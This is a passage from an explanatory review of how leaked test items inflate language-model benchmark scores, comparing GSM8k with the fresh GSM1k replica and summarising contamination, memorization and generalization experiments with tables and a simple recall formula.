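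The individual differences are close to the smallest that GSM8k can detect. If two models each solve about half of its 1,319 test questions, and we treat their errors as independent (as Kocyigit and Yildirim do), the margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim's margins also leave out variation between training runs. The advantage reappeared in both model families and on a programming test, which is better evidence than any individual difference.

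When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, the test solutions became more likely for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and less likely for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to solve new problems while losing the test solutions they had memorized. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, because they used five copies, which is below the turning point, and measured accuracy rather than likelihood.

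This matters for the correlation across finished models because likelihood and accuracy can diverge after the leak. A model's score may appear uninflated at the end of its main training, then become inflated once the developer tunes the model for mathematics or conversation.

### From correct answers to a score gap

A leak produces a score gap only if it raises accuracy on the original test more than on the comparison test. Opoku and Banahene measured how much of a leak's effect a reworded test can detect. They rewrote each of 200 GSM8k test problems twice, changing the names, objects and sentence structure but keeping the numbers, reasoning and answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three epochs on 1,000 texts that included 100 of the original problems.

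| Problems | Version | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | Original | 46.0 | 61.0 | +15.0 |
| Leaked | Rewrites | 48.5 | 57.0 | +8.5 |
| Not leaked | Original | 49.0 | 40.0 | −9.0 |
| Not leaked | Rewrites | 51.5 | 42.5 | −9.0 |

The difference in accuracy between the original wording and the rewrites rose by 6.5 points for the leaked problems and did not change for the others. The fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic in general, so accuracy fell on the problems left out. Compared with those problems, the leak added 24 points on the original wording (95% interval 8 to 40) and 17.5 points on the rewrites (3.5 to 31.5). Nearly three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to wording the model had never seen.

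Opoku and Banahene give no confidence interval for the 6.5 points. Their interval for the share of the benefit that carried over runs from 19% to 168%, and a share of 100% or more would mean that the leak raised scores on the rewrites at least as much as on the originals. The originals' 4-point lead after training wasn't significant either (p = 0.23). From this one run, we can't rule out that the true change was zero. Opoku and Banahene also attribute the exact zero on the other half partly to luck.

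They therefore repeated the experiment on four models, with four training runs each:

| Model | Effect of the leak on original wording (points) | Effect on rewrites (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The intervals for the average effects are 18.0 to 32.5 points on the original wording and 12.5 to 26.0 on the rewrites, so both effects are clearly above zero. An estimated 76% of the effect carried over to the rewrites, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The extra runs did little to narrow that interval because every run used the same 200 problems. OLMo-2-1B's effect is large partly because training on the included problems protected the model's score on them from falling. In one run, its score fell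 34 points on the problems left out.

GSM1k problems have new numbers and new answers, so a model that has memorized the solution to a GSM8k problem can use it on a rewrite of that problem but not on a GSM1k problem. In this experiment, the GSM8k problems left out of training are therefore a better stand-in for GSM1k than the rewrites. Compared with scores on those left-out problems, the leak raised scores on the leaked problems by about 25 points. A test like GSM1k should therefore reveal most of a leak that a paraphrase audit would miss.

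This also gives a rough idea of how much leakage a score gap could reflect. If leaking problems raises accuracy on them by 25 points, leaking a tenth of GSM8k would produce a gap of 2.5 points, close to the average for the open models in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the 25-point figure comes from small models tested straight after fine-tuning. If later training weakened the effect, the leak would need to cover more of the test to produce the same gap.

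The effect can be much larger than 25 points. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, researchers trained three models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B) on 660 of GSM8k's test problems, five times each, and held out the other 659. They sampled 50 answers to every question and recorded the share that were correct, which they called the question's solve probability. This differs from the likelihood of the question's text.

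For Llama-2-7B, the average solve probability on the full test rose from 22% to 54%. If the problems left out of training didn't change, the leaked ones must have gained about 65 points on average. The model's answers also became much less varied. They mostly followed a single path on leaked questions but spread over many on the others. This is what one would expect if the model was reciting stored solutions.

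### Test problems compared with training problems

Training on GSM8k's public training problems can raise the test score almost as much as training on the test itself. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, continued the training of nine models with several kinds of material, including GSM8k's training problems and its test problems with their answers:

| Model | GSM8k accuracy before (%) | After training problems (%) | After test problems (%) |
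|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-500M | 5.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| InstructLM-1.3B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.6 | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.7 | 61.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.3 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

Four of the five smallest models did better after training on the training problems, which are nearly six times as numerous as the test problems. The four largest did better after training on the test problems, but only by 1 to 4 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models learned mainly from the variety of examples, while the larger ones also memorized them.

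These models were not tested on fresh equivalent items, where most of the gain from the training problems should have carried over but any gain from memorizing test items should have disappeared.

The same study shows why correlations across finished models should be interpreted with caution. Xu and colleagues computed a contamination score for each model from its responses to a set of probing questions. Across all models and conditions, this score correlated at 0.86 with GSM8k accuracy. But when they trained the 72-billion-parameter model on the test problems, its accuracy rose by 16 points while its contamination score stayed at about 66%. They believe the Qwen2.5 models had already seen GSM8k, which could explain the high starting value. Another possibility is that larger models tend to score higher on both measures.

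### What leaked paraphrases hide

When test items leak in reworded form, the likelihood of the original text may be a weak indicator of the exposure. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* describes a second version of its experiment, in which models trained on paraphrased GSM8k questions with the numbers, answers and written solutions unchanged.

The researchers tested these models on the original questions. To summarize the results, they grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them, and averaged the absolute change in solve probability first within groups and then across them:

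| Model | Change after leak of originals (points) | Change after leak of paraphrases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.5 | 22.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.3 | 19.1 |

These figures include losses as well as gains, so they don't measure improvement in accuracy alone. For Llama-2-7B, at least, most of the change after training on the original items was gains. Training on paraphrases changed the models' performance on the originals by 70% to 90% as much as training on the originals did.

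A likelihood audit of these models would need to include the solutions, which leaked word for word. The leak did not contain the original wording of the questions, so the likelihood of the questions alone should rise less, even though the models answer many of them from memory.

A leak's effect on a comparison test depends on how that test was made. If the test consists of paraphrases, a leak of paraphrases helps with both versions, and the gap may close or reverse. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's 2026 reanalysis of Llama-2-7B models trained under known conditions. A leak of the original test gave the originals an 18.7-point advantage over paraphrases, while a leak of paraphrases gave them a 9.1-point disadvantage. Legitimate training problems changed the difference by only −1.2 points.

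In the second attempt at the ARC experiment, the rewrites changed each question but kept its four options, and the model had memorized the text of the correct option. Its accuracy rose to 100% on the originals and 98% on the rewrites, so there was no measurable gap to reveal the leak. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, about 20 of the 49 points gained from the leak remained.

A newly written test such as GSM1k avoids this problem because its questions have different answers, so it keeps most of its power to detect training on leaked paraphrases of GSM8k.

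New questions don't always help, however. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on leaked questions from MMLU or from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with three exposures to each question. They compared it with a version that trained without the leak:

| Questions | TruthfulQA, clean (%) | TruthfulQA, leaked (%) | MMLU, clean (%) | MMLU, leaked (%) |
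|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 28.7 | 97.6 | 45.1 | 89.2 |
| Paraphrases of leaked questions | 24.9 | 97.1 | 43.4 | 87.5 |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 26.9 | 86.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |

For MMLU, the model gained 44 points on the leaked questions and 7 on the others, so its score drop on a fresh replica would reflect most of the gain from the leak. For TruthfulQA, the gain on other questions was 59 points out of 69. The model may have learned a pattern that marks the correct answers throughout the benchmark. If a replica reproduced this pattern, the score drop would miss most of the gain from the leak.

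Grade school arithmetic is probably closer to MMLU than to TruthfulQA, since each problem has its own answer. But practice on leaked problems can also improve a model's general skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that after reinforcement learning, their contaminated models also did somewhat better on GSMPlus, a test made by altering GSM8k problems. After supervised fine-tuning, they did better only on GSM8k. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret the GSMPlus gain as real improvement, although some of it could come from memory because every GSMPlus problem is a variation on a leaked one.

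### Whether the likeliest items gain most

Memorization should raise accuracy most on the items whose likelihood rises most. The experiments closest to testing this compare groups of items. Schaeffer and colleagues connect likelihood with success through solution length, and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* tracks how each question's solve probability changes. Neither compares the rise in an item's likelihood with that item's gain in accuracy.

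A direct test would compare a clean model with a copy that was also trained on the test items. For each leaked item, researchers would measure how much the copy's likelihood of generating the item and its probability of solving it differ from the clean model's, then check whether the two differences rise together. They would have to compare items that the clean model solved about equally often, because an item it always solved can't improve, and such items may also have text that is easy to predict. Otherwise, the items with the highest likelihood could show the smallest gains in solve probability even if memorization caused every gain.

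One answer per question would be too noisy. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* tested the same clean Llama-2 model twice and found that the results for a question differed by an average of 19 points with one answer per question and 4 points with 50.

Choosing items by their results would also mislead. For 25 leaked problems that their model newly solved after training, Opoku and Banahene found that accuracy on rewrites had risen by 40 points. The same calculation on problems left out of training gave a rise of 25 points, so the 40-point rise is weaker evidence of a leak than it appears. When a model happens to start solving one version of a problem, its accuracy on other versions is likely to rise too, with or without a leak.

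Leaking test items into training may not help a model more on those items than on the rest of the test. In an earlier experiment with two models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, Opoku and Banahene leaked 60 of 120 arithmetic problems. Compared with models that had practised on related problems, the leaked models' advantage on original problems over rewritten ones was 2.0 points larger in one case (interval 0.6 to 3.4) and 4.3 points larger in the other (−1.8 to 10.4). This increase was about as large on the 60 problems left out as on the 60 leaked ones. They think the models had learned the wording typical of the whole set. Finding that gains aren't concentrated on particular items is therefore evidence against memorization of those items, but it doesn't prove that the test never leaked.

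## Why overfit models still solve most of the new problems

Overfit models lose only a modest part of their accuracy on GSM1k. In the November results, three of the models with the largest score gaps kept more than four fifths of their GSM8k scores:

| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Share of GSM8k score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 89 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 82 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | 91 |

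Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B (54.4%), a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an overfit model is worse at reasoning than its benchmark score suggests, but not necessarily bad at it.

### Recalling some answers and working out others

A simple formula shows how much memorization would produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model can work out a share a of problems of this kind, and has also memorized the answers to a share m of the original items. On the fresh replica it has to work everything out, so it scores a. On the original test it also recalls the answers to a share m of the problems it can't work out, which make up 1 − a of the test:

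original score = a + m(1 − a)

score gap = m(1 − a)

To estimate m, we divide the gap by the share of GSM1k problems that the model gets wrong. This gives about an eighth for both Phi-2 and Yi-6B-Chat, and 29% for Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd's gap is smaller than Yi-6B-Chat's but implies more than twice as much recall, because Math-Shepherd can solve three quarters of the problems without recalling them.

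If Phi-2 recalls the answers to an eighth of GSM8k's test set, that covers about 165 problems. It could have solved half of those anyway, so recall adds only about 82 correct answers, or 6 percentage points.

The formula assumes that recall causes the whole gap and that the two tests are equally hard. If GSM1k were 2 points harder than GSM8k for Phi-2, the estimate of m would fall to about 9%, and if it were 2 points easier, the estimate would rise to 16%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 5% to 20%.

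Another assumption is that the memorized items are no harder or easier than the rest. Without it, we can infer very little about m from the gap. If Phi-2 had memorized only problems it couldn't otherwise solve, memorizing 6% of the test would produce its gap. If it had mostly memorized problems it could already solve, the share could be as high as 57%, which is every problem it got right.

### Why a strong model's gap stays small

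Recall can add points only on problems that a model would otherwise get wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong. The table shows the expected score gap for different abilities and amounts of recall:

| Problems the model can work out (%) | Gap if it recalls 12% of the test (points) | Gap if it recalls 30% (points) | Gap if it recalls everything (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
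| 75 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 25.0 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 95 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

For a model with 95% accuracy, a gap has to reach about 1.7 points to be distinguishable from chance on tests of this length. The model would need to recall about a third of GSM8k for its expected gap to be that large. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points is compatible with no recall, but also with recall of about 30% of the test.

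The same ceiling effect may explain why gaps shrink as models in a family get larger. These are the estimates for two families in the November results:

| Model | GSM1k (%) | Score gap (points) | Implied recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math 13B | 59.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Xwin-Math 70B | 77.2 | 3.4 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.0 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 90.0 | 1.4 | 14 |

The gap nearly halves from one Xwin-Math model to the other, but the implied recall hardly changes. The estimates are rough, and the one for Llama 3 70B Instruct could be off by more than 20 percentage points. Even so, a smaller gap doesn't have to mean less memorization.

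Looking separately at problems that a clean model usually gets wrong is one way around the ceiling, because recall can raise scores the most on those problems. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* groups questions this way, using a clean model fine-tuned on 1,840 general instruction examples and 660 of GSM8k's training problems. Outsiders rarely have such a model for comparison.

### Two explanations for the small gaps of frontier models

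Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models of 2024 had little or no gap. The models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if their training data included GSM8k problems, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of that data.

They lean towards the first explanation because of Mistral Large, which scored 85.3% on GSM8k and 85.4% on GSM1k. They consider it the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and they doubt the company cleaned the training data for only its largest model.

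The ceiling effect makes the first explanation plausible. If Mistral Large recalled 12% of GSM8k, its expected gap would be only 1.8 points, which is within sampling error of the measured gap of −0.1. Mistral could have trained all its models on the same leaked items, and the largest might still have shown no clear gap.

But the ceiling effect can't explain every difference within the family. Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct solved 84.6% of GSM1k, about the same as Mistral Large, yet its gap was 2.6 points. Recall could raise the two models' scores on the old problems by about the same amount at most, so the difference between their gaps must come from chance, the training data or something else about the models.

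Mistral Large may not be a special case either. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a gap of 0.9 points, although it solved only 42% of GSM1k. Recall could have raised such a low score a lot, but the gap implies a recall of less than 2% (sampling error allows up to about 8%). So at least one Mistral model showed little overfitting without being strong.

High ability is enough to explain a small gap between a model's scores on the original and fresh items, so we can't tell from a small gap whether the training data contained test items. A strong model trained on moderately contaminated data would score nearly the same on each set as a strong model trained on clean data.

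### How training on test items can teach a method

The formula treats skill and recall as separate, but a leaked test item can increase both. For example, the solution to GSM8k's letter problem multiplies James's 12 pages per week by 52 to get 624. A model that trains on this solution may memorize the answer, and it may also get better at converting weekly amounts to yearly ones.

A model can't reuse a memorized answer on GSM1k, but it can still use the method. In one GSM1k problem, a street musician named Bernie breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the solver must find the cost over a year, which is 3 × 3 × 52, or $468.

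A leak is harder to detect when the model learns methods from it as well as answers. Suppose a leak raises the share of problems a model can work out from 50% to 60%, and the model also memorizes 12% of the test. Its score on the original test rises to 64.8%, a gain of nearly 15 points, but that is only 4.8 points above its score on fresh problems. The other 10 points are a real improvement on problems of this kind, even though they came from training on the test.

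### Experiments in which memorization and skill grow together

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. (They are a different group from the Xie and colleagues who developed ReCaLL.) Each puzzle has two to eight characters who make statements about one another. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which.

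The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and tested them on new ones. To measure memorization, they made small changes to the training puzzles, such as replacing one statement so that the solution changed. They then calculated the share of puzzles that a model solved in the original form but not in the changed one. This share reached about 50% for the eight-character puzzles.

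Accuracy on new puzzles nevertheless kept rising as memorization increased, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. GPT-4o mini could solve almost no eight-character puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning, it solved 52% of new ones.

Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. Most of the wrong answers still identified some characters correctly, so the model may have learned from those parts. GPT-4o mini improved when at least half the answers were right, but not when all of them were wrong.

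Memorization was greater on the harder puzzles, but the formula assumes that recall is unrelated to difficulty. If the same is true of GSM8k, models mostly recall problems they couldn't otherwise solve, and a given amount of recall produces a larger gap than the formula predicts. A strong model's small gap would then reflect less memorization than the table of expected gaps suggests.

In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) come close to testing the formula on GSM8k itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on its training problems and tracked the models' answers to each problem during training. On some problems, a model first reached the right answer with its own steps and only later copied the given solution, while on others it went straight from wrong answers to copying.

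For each training problem, they recorded the model's best accuracy before it started copying. The average over all problems corresponds to *a* in the formula, but it is measured on the same items that the model went on to memorize. This average closely matched accuracy on GSM8k's test problems across many training runs, with an R² of 0.94 for Llama and 0.97 for Gemma. Final accuracy on the training problems predicted test accuracy poorly, because several models reached nearly 100% on the training problems but had very different test scores.

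Kang and colleagues chose the threshold for "copying" to make the two accuracies agree, which makes the match look somewhat better than it is. But they used one threshold for all runs of a given model on a given dataset, so the agreement across runs is still informative. It suggests that memorizing solutions adds to a model's problem-solving ability without replacing it.

The researchers also found that starting the response with a harmless phrase such as "We know that" sharply reduced accuracy on problems the model had rarely solved before it began copying. The model usually still solved the problems it had been able to work out earlier.

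### Accuracy can hold steady while likelihood falls

When a model is trained for much longer, its likelihood and accuracy can stop moving together. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MetaMathQA, which is partly derived from GSM8k's training problems. They compared the model after three and ten passes through the data.

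Accuracy on GSM8k's test problems was 75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten, while the perplexity of the written test solutions rose to about 4.5 times its earlier value. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so the average log-likelihood fell by about 1.5 per token. The model had concentrated its probability on particular ways of writing a solution and gave low probabilities to other valid ones, but it still solved about as many problems.

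This is another reason to interpret a solution's likelihood cautiously. A model can train heavily on material derived from the benchmark, keep a high score and still assign a low likelihood to the official test solutions. Math-Shepherd may be a similar case, since it has a large gap and a relatively low likelihood, although it was trained differently.

The additional training did lower some scores. When a neutral sentence came before the response, the model's average GSM8k accuracy was 74.1% after three passes and 72.4% after ten. Its average on six other tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Nearly half of that drop comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where both versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so answer-format problems may be partly responsible.

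### Improvement from a single problem

Training on a problem can also improve a model without teaching it much new mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on 1,209 problems. Nearly all the other problems they tried, including an easy one about wind pressure on a sail, raised accuracy by about 30 points or more.

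The model mastered the training problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving. Its average over six mathematics tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model eventually filled its solution to the training problem with unreadable multilingual text, while its solutions to the test problems stayed normal and accurate.

One training problem can't teach the methods needed for 500 varied competition problems, so the training must mostly have made the model use skills it already had. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Some of the MATH-500 gain could also come from recall, since the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many of that test's problems word for word. But Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also improved, so recall probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

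Leaked test items might raise a model's GSM8k and GSM1k scores by similar amounts by getting it to use arithmetic it already knew. The gap between the two scores would not reveal this.

### GSM8k problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

Other tests change GSM8k's problems in ways that GSM1k does not. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8k test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, usually did worse on the new versions, with drops ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

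Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores more than changing the names did. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 87.0% on the original problems, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. We would expect this if some models had memorized the original answers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause.

Harder arithmetic could also contribute to the score drop. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original total is 62 toys, while the new totals range from 100 to 500. However, they report that the models could still calculate accurately with numbers as large as those in the new problems.

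Adding two clauses to each problem lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 79.1% to 41.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 94.9% to 88.0%.

The largest drops came from adding clauses that should not have affected the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points compared with GSM8k, depending on the model, with GPT-4o losing 32 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

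A re-test in March 2026 casts doubt on that conclusion. It used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant.

Only 117 of the 945 usable problems passed this check. One problem that passed mentioned unpaid leave in an earlier month than the question asked about. One that failed said officials had later changed some of a basketball player's three-pointers to two-pointers, which could reasonably change the answer.

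On the unfiltered problems, the drops were similar to those of 2024. On the 117 filtered problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its better result here comes from cleaner questions rather than progress in AI. Many apparent reasoning failures may have been reasonable interpretations of ambiguous problems.

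The filter is itself a language model, so it may tend to approve the clauses that language models find easy to ignore. A second model used as the filter kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% for the first, and often disagreed with it, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 problems, the stricter test could miss a real drop of a few points, but it is good evidence against a collapse like the one reported in 2024, at least for these three models.

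### Where the carried-over skill stops

Some weaker models had trouble with unfamiliar numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8k problems with ones of up to seven digits. To separate faulty reasoning from calculation slips, they had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program, then ran the program. If it gave the right answer, only the calculation was wrong.

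Larger numbers caused more faulty reasoning, even though the required steps stayed the same. When the numbers grew from their original length to the millions, the error rate rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 4 points for Phi-3 Mini, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. A weaker model can therefore do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k with methods that work reliably only for small numbers.

Changing the rules can reduce accuracy much more. In the logic puzzles, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell almost to zero when Xie and colleagues made knights lie and knaves tell the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar result in a navigation task when the directions changed from absolute to relative. A model trained to imitate written solutions fell from 80.8% accuracy per step to 1.3%, while one trained by reinforcement learning rose to 91.8%. A model's training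 method, as well as its training data, can therefore affect whether its skill carries over.

Success on new items from the same benchmark doesn't guarantee success on related benchmarks either. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a second benchmark in a similar field:

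| Benchmark used for training | Before training (%) | Leaked half after (%) | Other half after (%) | Related benchmark, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 and 27.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 and 49.2 |

On MuSR, scores rose by more than 20 points, but the leaked half gained almost no more than the other half, so a fresh replica would probably show a gap close to zero. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to the related benchmark. On MBPP, most of the gain was limited to the leaked items.

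In the MuSR experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the training solutions, so Olmo 3 may have learned from a stronger model's reasoning as well as from the test items. Olmo 3 was also near chance on the benchmark related to MuSR from the start, so its lack of improvement there is weak evidence that the skill doesn't transfer. Its score on the programming benchmark related to MBPP rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after it was trained on reworded MBPP problems.

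GSM1k can't be used to distinguish shallow from broader generalization. Phi-2's 50.4% is good evidence that it could solve new grade school word problems in a familiar format, but it isn't evidence of how Phi-2 would do on other kinds of mathematics. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark with a second one from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance.
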